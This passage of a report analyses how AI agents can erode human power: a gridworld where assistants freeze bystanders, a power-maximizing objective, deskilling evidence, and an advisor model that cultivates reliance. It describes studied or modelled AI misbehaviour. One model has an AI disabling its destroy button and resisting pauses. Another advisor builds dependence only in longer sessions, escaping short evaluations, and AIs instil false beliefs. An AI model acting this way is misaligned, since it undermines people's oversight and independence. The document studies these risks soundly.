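A theorem in the paper gives a sufficient condition for an assistant to leave a bystander less empowered. A trade-off action raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. If the trained assistant chooses trade-off actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the bystander loses more from those extra choices than they gain from everything else the assistant does differently, the bystander is less empowered overall. This follows almost directly from the theorem's assumptions, because it assumes a limit on the other gains rather than deriving one. But it still shows why the assistant's choices matter as well as the opportunities in the environment.

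The paper tests this in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated rooms with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, earn a point and get a new goal elsewhere. An assistant can rearrange the boxes for the user. The researchers generated 400 rooms of 5 × 5 squares, 100 for each of four levels of capability. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. An assistant that acted at random served as the baseline.

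This table gives the share of rooms in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was large for the two more capable assistants but not statistically significant for the two less capable ones, even though the rooms were the same. The researchers suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximizes empowerment assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's options, so it has already allowed for those movements and has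 less reason to stop them.

Some of the harm came from neglect. In one room, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box. This counts as disempowerment because the assistant is compared with one that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander. If the comparison were with an idle assistant, leaving the box in place would count as no loss. Choosing this reference raises the same problem as choosing the baseline for an impact penalty.

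The range of 27% to 96% is for these small rooms, not an estimate for real offices. The generator places the user where boxes can trap them, so that the assistant has something to do. The measurements cover only the next three steps and assume that everybody moves at random after the first action. The definition also counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so the percentages don't show how much bystanders lost. The more useful finding is how much the rate changes with the objective, because a designer can choose the objective.

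The researchers also tried making the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 106 rooms where an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the rooms and made no significant difference in the others. Bystanders earned more reward and users earned less.

In the permit office, the head is the user and the caseworkers are bystanders. Including the caseworkers' empowerment in the objective would give the agent a reason to leave them some decisions that matter. Permits would probably be slower as a result, much as the user in Disempower-Grid gets less reward, and the head might prefer a supplier whose agent ignores the caseworkers' empowerment. The designer would also have to decide how much weight each person gets. The paper uses equal weights and acknowledges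 that there is no obviously correct choice.

### Adding up everyone's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that covers everyone the AI affects, including its user. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the theory and derives most of the formulas from axioms. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear connection with people's ability to achieve goals.

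In the 2026 theory, a goal g is a set of states in which a person has what they want. A person's goal attainment C in state s is

C(s) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise C(s) = γₕ · E[C(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor below 1. If the process ends outside g, C is 0. Attainment is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If γₕ is 0.9 per month, a permit that is certain to arrive in two months gives the applicant an attainment of 0.81. The AI doesn't guess which goal a person actually has. It needs a model of how the person would act for each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make.

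Individual power combines a person's attainment across all possible goals:

Iₕ(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals, and the result is in bits. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The parameter ζ must be above 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

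The aggregate across people is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ(s))

where the sum now runs over people. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the aggregate favours those with little power. The 2026 theory allows any ξ above 0. The 2025 version requires at least 1 and uses 1. With ξ = 1, three ways of dividing 6 bits between two people give very different results:

| First person | Second person | Sum of 2^(−I) | Aggregate P |
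|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 6 bits | 0 bits | 1.02 | −0.02 |

The aggregate for two people with 3 bits each is 2, less than either has, so it isn't an average. It is useful mainly for comparing arrangements for the same group of people.

At ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing their only bit. Heitzig and Potham relate this to minimal individual rights. But the protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. Suppose the 20 caseworkers and 1,000 applicants all have 1 bit, and a handover reduces every caseworker to 0 bits. The aggregate still rises if each applicant gains about 0.03 bits. The designer would have to set ξ to about 10 to ensure that no gain for 1,000 applicants could outweigh one caseworker's last bit. That choice is a value judgement, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge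 that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

Long-term power combines the aggregates at all present and future times:

L(sₜ) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ]

The sum runs over times u from the present time t on, and γᵣ is the AI's discount factor. A higher η gives more weight to a steady level of power over time, and a higher ρ gives more weight to certainty. With two periods, η = ρ = 1 and almost no discounting, long-term power is 1 if the aggregate is 2 in both periods. If the aggregate falls from 3 to 1, its average is the same, but long-term power is about 0.68.

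The AI then prefers actions that lead to a higher L, without always choosing the highest. Its preference is

probability of action a ∝ (E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−βᵣ)

where s′ is the state after the action. With βᵣ = 5, an action that is sure to leave one more bit of long-term power is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham keep βᵣ finite because the measure will almost certainly leave out some important aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it fully might sacrifice those.

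In the permit office, this approach would compare the available actions by what they leave people able to do. It doesn't require a designer to predict what would have happened without the AI. A handover would count even if the office head ordered it before the agent chose.

Human power can also serve as a limit, which is closer to an impact penalty. The AI helps its user but may take an action only if people's expected long-term power is at least as high as it would be if their aggregate power stayed at today's level forever. Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. If other organisations' decisions were already reducing people's power, every option open to the agent, including doing nothing, might be forbidden.

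### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version of the objective in a gridworld where a locked door separates a human from part of the room. The robot didn't know the human's goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The objective can therefore produce useful help in a small world with one person, but the experiment didn't test how the AI would share power among people or whether they would come to depend on it. The 2026 paper contains proofs and simple models but no learning experiment.

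Most of the predictions about the AI's behaviour come from these simple models. The AI would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly when they have too many. It would make binding commitments about how it will respond, so that people can plan. It would generally divide money equally between two people.

The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation before following an order. In one model, a person gives or confirms the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies attainment by 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, the person's attainment is 0.89. One request for confirmation raises it to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly, so the AI asks once and then obeys. If it never obeyed, the person could not reach the goal.

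In the permit office, this suggests that the agent would ask the head to confirm the handover and then carry it out. Asking for confirmation would catch a request made by mistake, but the head makes these requests deliberately. Heitzig and Potham expect that such an AI would also teach people useful skills, which might keep the caseworkers able to do the checks. They describe this expectation as an intuition and don't derive it.

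Some predictions are less reassuring. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less well. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making research discoveries that only it can understand. AUP would penalize that gain, but Heitzig and Potham's objective would not, as long as people's own power rose. They consider it debatable whether such a gain is a problem.

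### When dependence counts as power

The main difficulty is that the theory calculates goal attainment by assuming the AI follows its actual policy, so the AI's help is included. A person who can achieve a great deal with a helpful AI but nothing without it therefore counts as powerful.

Suppose the head of the permit office could reliably achieve any of four goals for the office before the agent arrived, which is 2 bits. If the agent takes every file, she can achieve any of 16 goals with its help (4 bits), but only one without it (0 bits) after the caseworkers lose their skills. If the agent leaves the caseworkers some files, she can achieve any of eight goals with its help (3 bits) and still any of four without it (2 bits). The full handover scores higher on the measure, by 4 bits to 3.

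In the 2025 version's more cautious calculation, people plan as if the AI will take the worst action that its commitments allow. This assumption gives the AI a reason to make commitments, but the theory uses it only to model people's behaviour. The power measure still depends on what the AI is expected to do, rather than on what the person can guarantee.

Heitzig and Potham offer a partial answer. Designers could make the AI plan as if, at every step, it had some chance of ceasing to function. Dependence would then reduce long-term power in the AI's own calculations, because some of the futures it considers would contain people who have to manage without it. For the head, the effect can be estimated by averaging 2^(−I) over the time with and without the agent and converting the result back into bits:

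| Share of the future without the agent | Full handover | Partial handover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 5% | 3.2 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 10% | 2.7 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 50% | 0.9 bits | 2.4 bits |

The partial handover becomes the better choice once the share of the discounted future without the AI is above about 8%. Heitzig and Potham suggest a failure rate per step higher than 1 − γᵣ, which is 1% when γᵣ = 0.99. At that rate, permanent failures would leave about half or more of the discounted future without the AI, which would strongly favour the partial handover. If failures are brief, the share could be far smaller and the full handover could still be better.

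An agent that assumes a high failure rate would give up real benefits to prepare for a failure much less likely than it assumes, and the head could see this as a defect. Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the AI allow for a chance that it becomes corrupted and starts minimizing human power. This addresses the danger, which a simple shutdown doesn't pose, that a corrupted agent could use its authority against the people who rely on it.

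Dependence also affects whether people can switch the AI off. In another of the simple models, a person has more power while the AI is running, and the AI can disable its pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. Whether it leaves the pause button working depends on how much people rely on it. When people have a lot of power either way, it does so roughly if

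p · γᵣ · d < 1

where p is the chance per step that the person pauses the AI, and d is the number of bits its help adds. With γᵣ = 0.99 and d = 10, the AI leaves the button working only if p is below about one in ten. With d = 50, the limit is about one in fifty. An AI that protects human power by this measure could therefore become harder to pause as people come to depend on it.

Planning for failure may also be too narrow when there are many agents. If each of the 40 agents in the permit office plans only for its own failure, it can expect the head to replace it with a competitor's product. The head would then appear to lose little power from any one failure, even if nobody in the office could do the work without AI.

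## Counting the loss of human fallback capacity

To find out how much the permit office depends on AI, the city has to imagine switching off every AI system at once, including any that could replace another. Fallback capacity is what people and institutions could still do then, to an acceptable standard and within a stated time.

The city has to choose the task, the standard and the deadline. It might require the office to process 600 of its usual 1,000 applications a month, with errors in at most 2% of decisions, starting within 30 days of the shutdown. An office whose caseworkers need a year of retraining would fail that test, but it would pass if the deadline were a year.

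### Reachability without the AI

The loss of 0.72 calculated earlier for month 29 appears only if the desired state requires the caseworkers to check the building plans. If the state doesn't specify who checks them, the running agent keeps it reachable and the measured loss is zero.

One repair is to calculate reachability with only people acting. Let F(s, x) be the fallback reachability of outcome x from state s:

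F(s, x) = γᴺ if people could bring about x without AI in N months and N ≤ T, and otherwise F(s, x) = 0

Here x includes the required standard, T is the longest the city can wait, and γ is the discount factor per month. The repaired deviation is

d(s, b) = Σₓ wₓ · max(F(b, x) − F(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over a list of outcomes that the city wants people to be able to secure, and wₓ is the weight it gives each one. The agent loses λ · d from its reward, as before. In month 29 the caseworkers need 12 months to resume the checks, so with γ = 0.9 the measures compare as follows:

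| Measure for "the plans have been checked" | Starting office | Office in month 29 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability with the agent running | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fallback reachability, T = 24 months | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Fallback reachability, T = 6 months | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A short list of outcomes also avoids the earlier problem of penalizing the agent for new houses, since the city wouldn't list empty plots. Unlike in Heitzig and Potham's measure, the agent's help can't make up for the loss, because F leaves that help out. But the designer has to choose the baseline b, and if b is the starting office, every retirement still counts against the agent.

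The records that AI systems normally produce aren't enough to calculate F. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage data show tasks and outputs but not whether users are becoming more able to work alone. The city would need to know how good the caseworkers were before the agent arrived, how much they have practised since, how well they work unaided now, and how long they take to get back to the standard.

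*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a trial that could supply much of this evidence. Teams would receive an AI checking tool in random order until all had it, so researchers could compare teams that had used it for different lengths of time. Real breakdowns are less informative because a difficult task or a change of system can cause both the breakdown and the poor performance that follows.

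### What the deskilling studies found

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible polyps while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it (Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

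That is a large drop in a few months, but AI may not be the cause. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The patients differed too, though at least one difference should have raised the detection rate, because more of the later patients were men, who were more likely to have adenomas.

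*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the result is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because two secondary measures did not fall significantly. The first is weak counterevidence, since the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same relative drop as in the main result, and only narrowly missed statistical significance. The second is a better reason for doubt, since the doctors found as many advanced growths as before.

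A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
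| Seven with little experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with long experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors' skill declines while they use AI and recovers soon after they stop, the loss matters for a service that must resume within hours but hardly at all for one that can wait a few months.

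Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports that AI-supported training improved their later performance. In all three studies the doctors still performed the whole procedure themselves, so they kept practicing while they used AI, whereas caseworkers who hand over their zoning checks no longer practice them.

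Randomized experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which some participants had an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then lost it without warning. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of the remaining problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74%. The rule for excluding participants may have left more weak solvers in the AI group. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. Most of the harm was among people who had asked for direct answers. They solved 65%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked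 for answers may have differed in other ways.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library, and let half of them use AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz immediately afterwards (about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives 17%). They finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Four people who left all the code to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and again the participants chose their own approach.

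Anthropic cautions that the quiz measured immediate understanding and may not predict long-term skill. The developers were also learning something new, whereas the caseworkers would be losing something they already know. Testing people without AI can also be hard in practice. In one of the pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

There is fairly good evidence that AI use can reduce what people learn from a task, but much less that experienced workers lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such loss only in the Polish study. None of these studies followed people through years without practice, so they don't provide the retraining time that F requires.

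### Skilled people in an office that cannot run

An office can also lose fallback capacity by losing staff, even if the remaining caseworkers stay just as skilled, and testing their individual skills would not detect this. Suppose the 20 caseworkers practise regularly, but the head closes the trainee posts because the agent does the junior work. If two caseworkers retire each year, ten remain after five years. At 50 applications each, they can handle 500 a month, fewer than the 600 the city requires.

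Fan distinguishes between using existing expertise and forming new expertise, and argues that societies have historically recovered from technological change by forming new expertise. In the permit office, people formed it in the trainee posts.

Fallback also depends on records and suppliers. If only the agent can search the case files, a caseworker who takes over may not be able to tell why the office approved a plan last year. The surveying firms the office used to call may have closed. If the caseworkers need 3 months to refresh their skills, the archive needs 6 months of work, and hiring and training new staff takes 18 months, then N is 18 even if all three happen at once. Fallback reachability is then 0.15, whereas an estimate based only on the caseworkers' skills would have been 0.73.

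These institutional losses are easier to measure than losses of skill. The city can count its trainee posts and ask a surveyor whether the firm still takes manual work, without running a randomized trial. But the agent usually controls neither, which makes them harder to include in its reward.

### How fast unused capacity decays

Suppose the permit office starts with its full fallback capacity, enough for 1,000 applications a month, and loses 9% of the remaining capacity each year it goes unused. It has 62% left after five years and 57% after six, so it falls below a 60% minimum in the sixth year. That year's loss is under 6 percentage points, the smallest so far, so the year the office fails the requirement may look the least worrying.

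The 9% is an assumption, and the date depends heavily on it:

| Annual decay | Capacity after five years | Year in which it falls below 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 26th |
| 9% | 62% | 6th |
| 15% | 44% | 4th |

The rates in the table come from Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Sahoo argues that it wears away institutions' ability to contest and change an AI's recommendations, because budgets and experts keep going to the latest emergency. The model describes this capacity, C, by the rule

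Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ · (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

Dₜ is the share of decisions that institutions leave to AI, and δ is the yearly loss of human fallback capacity from delegation. Uₜ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise, and α is the loss from disuse. As capacity falls, institutions delegate more, which makes capacity fall faster. This is plausible because an official who can no longer judge a recommendation has more reason to accept it. With δ = 0.08 and α = 0.09, Sahoo finds that capacity takes 15 to 20 years to drop below the level from which institutions can recover. With other rates, it takes between 8 and 50 years.

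Sahoo presents the existence of a point past which recovery fails as robust because it appears at every rate tested. But the model's rule for capacity has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise and will eventually fall below any threshold if institutions keep delegating. The model also assumes that recovery fails below the threshold, so its runs can't be evidence that it does.

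The rates are largely assumptions too. To support α, Sahoo cites losses of 10–20% a month in cognitive skills and says that this scales to 8–12% a year, but it would compound to 72–93%. One of the works cited for the monthly figure is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", which suggests the opposite finding. A source for losses when organisations change personnel is an essay about superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

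Sahoo also checks the model against the US federal budget, and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, or 86% of all federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024. But $150 billion can't have been 86% of federal spending in 2007, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Even accurate budget figures would measure spending rather than what institutions can do, and most of the period came before AI had any large role in government. The timelines and the sixth year in the permit office are best read as illustrations of the feedback.

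### Skills that societies let go

Societies have let many skills lapse when a machine could do the work, usually to people's benefit. Cities no longer employ clerks to copy deeds by hand, for example, and nobody seems to miss the practice. A penalty on every lapsed skill would have discouraged adopting the typewriter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the few signs of deskilling from AI against a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies.

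This is a good reason not to preserve skills one by one. The city may not care whether a caseworker can draft a refusal letter without help, and it can give that outcome a weight of zero in the repaired penalty. The capacity to take back control is more general, and many skills can disappear without affecting it. A city has this capacity if people can notice that permits are going wrong, decide what should happen instead and get the work done another way, even if they have to hire someone or relearn part of the job.

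Earlier machines mostly preserved human fallback capacity. When calculators replaced mental arithmetic, people still decided what to calculate, and other people designed and repaired the calculators. An AI agent that checks plans, answers complaints and maintains its own software could replace the people who decide what to do as well as those who design and repair the tools.

People often learn to judge work by doing it, so someone who has never compared a building plan with a zoning map may not spot a bad comparison. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap between their two groups on debugging questions, and people need debugging skills to catch an AI's mistakes in code. The city might therefore stop most manual checks but keep enough of them to train people who can inspect the rest. The value of keeping them depends on how likely a failure is and how long people can wait. Keeping a fallback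 matters more in a hospital, where patients could die without one, than in a permit office, where the result would be a backlog.

### Charging an agent for other people's disuse

If the caseworkers' skills decline, it isn't clear how much of the loss the agent should be penalized for. The agent did the checks, but the head ordered it to, and the caseworkers could have practised on old files.

A reasonable rule would be to penalize the agent only for the loss of capacity that its own choices cause. Suppose the office loses 9 percentage points of capacity in a year if the agent works silently, and 6 if it explains its decisions and keeps records that people can read. An agent that works silently is then penalized for 3 points, because the other 6 follow from the head's decision to leave the caseworkers nothing to check. The agent would also be penalized for losses from reliance that it encouraged,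 for instance by discouraging the caseworkers from looking at its work.

Estimating the agent's share of the loss requires an experiment that varies how the AI helps. In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, participants chose whether to ask for answers or explanations, so the results don't show what would happen if the AI offered everyone explanations. Fan proposes an experiment that varies whether an AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation, and then tests how people perform without the AI.

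Penalizing the agent for all 9 points would bring back the interference problem from the sushi gridworld. The agent would have an incentive to withhold answers people want, or to make the caseworkers do exercises they didn't ask for.

The rule also fails when 40 suppliers share the work, each with an agent that handles one type of task. Suppose the caseworkers stay competent as long as they handle at least ten of the 40 types. Once they handle none, removing any one agent would return only one type to them, which is too little to restore their competence. The rule therefore penalizes none of the agents, although together they have eliminated the office's fallback capacity. The city could penalize each agent for a fortieth of the loss, but an agent that tried to preserve the caseworkers' skills would then get the same penalty as one that didn't. Requiring the office to keep a share of the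 work human-run would avoid dividing the blame, because the office decides how much to hand over.

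## Short assessments and losses that build up over years

Each handover in the permit office moves one of 40 types of task, or 2.5% of them, to the agent. Suppose the city forbids any change of more than 5% in a month. With one handover a month, the agent never breaks the rule, yet it does all the work after 40 months. A limit of 2% would block the first handover, but the head of the office could comply by handing over half a task type at a time.

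Engineers who build safeguards for AI agents face a faster version of this problem. *TRACE* (2026) describes agents that make dozens or hundreds of calls to software tools during one task, where each step can look safe alone even though the whole sequence is dangerous. *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes a monitor that estimates both the danger of each action and the risk that has built up since the task began, then allows, holds or blocks the action. But the monitor tracks risk only within a single task, whereas the head of the permit office sets 40 tasks over more than three years.

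### Where the total disappears

Designers usually train and assess an agent in episodes, which are stretches of activity with a set beginning and end, and add up its penalties within each one. With yearly episodes, the count in the permit office returns to zero every 12 months:

| Share of task types handed over | Month 1 | Month 17 | Month 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That month only | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
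| Since the start of the year | 2.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Since the agent arrived | 2.5% | 42.5% | 100% |

The yearly count is lower in month 40 than in month 17, although by then the caseworkers have nothing left to hand over.

Discounting also shrinks the total, because it gives later penalties less weight than earlier ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 per month, an agent planning in month 1 counts the 40 handovers as a total of 44% instead of 100%. If the real damage comes in month 61, when the city discovers that nobody can run the office, the agent gives that damage less than 5% of its full weight.

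The stepwise inaction baseline resets every month, so each comparison starts from an office that already has its earlier losses. If the designer can get the penalty to register handovers at all, the 40 charges add up to the full amount. But the agent weighs each charge against that month's gain, and if the first handover is worth its charge, the last one is too. The last few may harm the city far more than the first, because they end the practice that kept the caseworkers competent.

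### An advisor that can only talk

Influence can also build up when an AI only gives advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this case to examine boxing, an old AI safety proposal to let a system answer questions but give it no other way to act. People can come to depend on a boxed system, although boxing seems safe because they can always ignore the answers. Oberman gives the example of an assistant that provides driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't work out the route alone.

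In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the advisor sends a message. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes by the rule

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) · εₜ + η · (1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, δ sets how quickly reliance fades, and 1 − εₜ is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, the first message raises ε from 0 to 10% and the second raises it to 19%.

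Oberman defines the person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the advisor says:

W(x, ε) = max over the person's plans of [min over the advisor's messages of V]

V is the total discounted value of what follows from situation x, judged by the person's original aims. The person chooses the best plan assuming that the advisor will send the most damaging messages, and the calculation holds ε fixed.

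Suppose someone chooses every round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0, and would always choose the hard one if left alone. At influence ε, a hostile advisor could steer them to the easy task in a share ε of the rounds, so they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. This holds even if the advisor recommends the hard task every time. The results are then unharmed, but the person could not resist if the advisor began steering them to the easy task. Oberman connects this to the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone does.

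Oberman's measure therefore avoids the main problem with Heitzig and Potham's, which counts the AI's expected help as part of a person's power. If the head of the permit office followed the agent's advice on every file, she could guarantee nothing by Oberman's measure, however good the permits were.

### When cultivating reliance pays

Oberman assumes that the advisor's reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on an advisor more also approve of it more, because they second-guess the same answer less:

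approval = q + αε

The number q is the approval that the message earns by its content, and α is how much extra approval comes from reliance. The advisor can send the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance. It can instead send a cultivating message, which is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. That message costs c in approval now and brings a little more approval in every later round. If the relationship never ends, the first cultivating message pays for itself when γ is above

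γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Oberman's example uses α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so γ* is about 0.909. At γ = 0.95, sending a cultivating message loses 0.1 and eventually gains 0.19.

If each session lasts τ rounds and reliance then returns to zero, a message in the first round returns only αη(γ + γ² + … + γ^(τ−1)). That comes to 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the cost of 0.1, and to 0.102 in a session of 16. An advisor that maximizes approval therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. The same formulas give its best policy for longer sessions:

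| Rounds in a session | Cultivating messages | Influence they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

The sixteenth round makes little difference by itself, since it leads to one cultivating message and 1% of influence. The growth after that is more worrying. With no final round, the advisor stops cultivating when its influence reaches 47%, because less behaviour is left to win over and each message gains less. A more patient advisor, with γ = 0.99, continues to about 90%.

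The reward is the same in every row. A developer who tested an approval-trained advisor only in short sessions could find no cultivation, then release it in a product where it talks to the same people for months.

### What a check, a cap and a reset achieve

One safeguard is a check at deployment. In Oberman's version, the developer certifies how much the person relies on the advisor at the start and requires that no message shift behaviour by more than ε, the share of behaviour that currently follows advice. Every message passes, because a message can only affect that share, even as ε grows. A stricter test of each message would not solve this, since a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the starting level of reliance, without regard to how long the relationship lasts, rules out a near-total loss.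 Like the stepwise baseline, the check fails because it measures each message against the dependence that earlier messages created.

A cap works better if it is set outside the conversation and the advisor can't loosen it. The city might require the head to decide 19 files in 20 before she sees any advice, which would hold ε to about 5%. Under a cap of ε̄, the guaranteed value that a person loses is at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². The most anyone could lose is 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.95 a 1% cap limits the loss to a fifth of the total, and a 5% cap allows a total loss. This bound covers the worst environment; in the example with the hard and easy tasks, a 5% cap limits the loss to 5%. The cap also restricts good advice as much as bad, and the advisor still has a reason to cultivate as long as the cap leaves room for one more cultivating message.

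A reset returns reliance to a low level after each session. If sessions are short enough (15 rounds in the example), an advisor that wants only approval has nothing to gain from cultivating reliance. An advisor with some other motive could still cultivate it, and the reset sets no fixed limit on how much influence it could gain within a session. By the last of 15 rounds, its influence could reach 13% at η = 0.01 and 77% at η = 0.1.

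Neither safeguard undoes what has already happened. Suppose the agent advises the head every month to scrap the paper archive, and a cap limits the chance that she complies to 5% each time. After 60 months, there is a 95% chance that she has scrapped it. Neither lowering the cap to zero nor a reset would then bring the archive back. The estimated loss also depends on the date of the assessment. An assessor in month 60 would put the expected loss at 95% of the archive's value, while an assessor in month 1 who applies a discount factor of 0.95 per month would put it at 49%.

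A reset is also harder in practice than the model suggests. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but ε is a habit of the person, and a developer can wipe only the AI's memory. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Only some of the chatbots remembered earlier sessions. Participants' views of how competent, useful and close the AI was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, including memory. If the same is true of reliance, it would remain after a memory wipe.

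Wiping the AI's memory may still make each message less seductive. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of context from 38 people and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed 45% more sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, when it had a stored profile of the user. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching off memory substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models in the comparison, but they still failed about 30% of the time. In Oberman's terms, a wipe would then lower η without returning ε to zero.

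Developers can also remove the incentive during training. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its next action, and that reward accounts for the future only through an overseer's approval. Such an agent has no reason to give up reward now to gain approval later, and users can still benefit from a long memory. But the overseer then has to foresee the long-term effects, and should not be the person who might come to rely on the agent.

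### How well the model fits people

The model assumes that reliance grows with use, and the evidence for that is mixed. In randomized trials with 3,534 people, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested AI models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people's desire to continue diverged from how much they enjoyed the conversations, which can be an early sign of dependence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The gap between how inclined participants were to seek advice from the AI and from close friends or family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one. That difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a one-time shift than the steady growth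 in the model.

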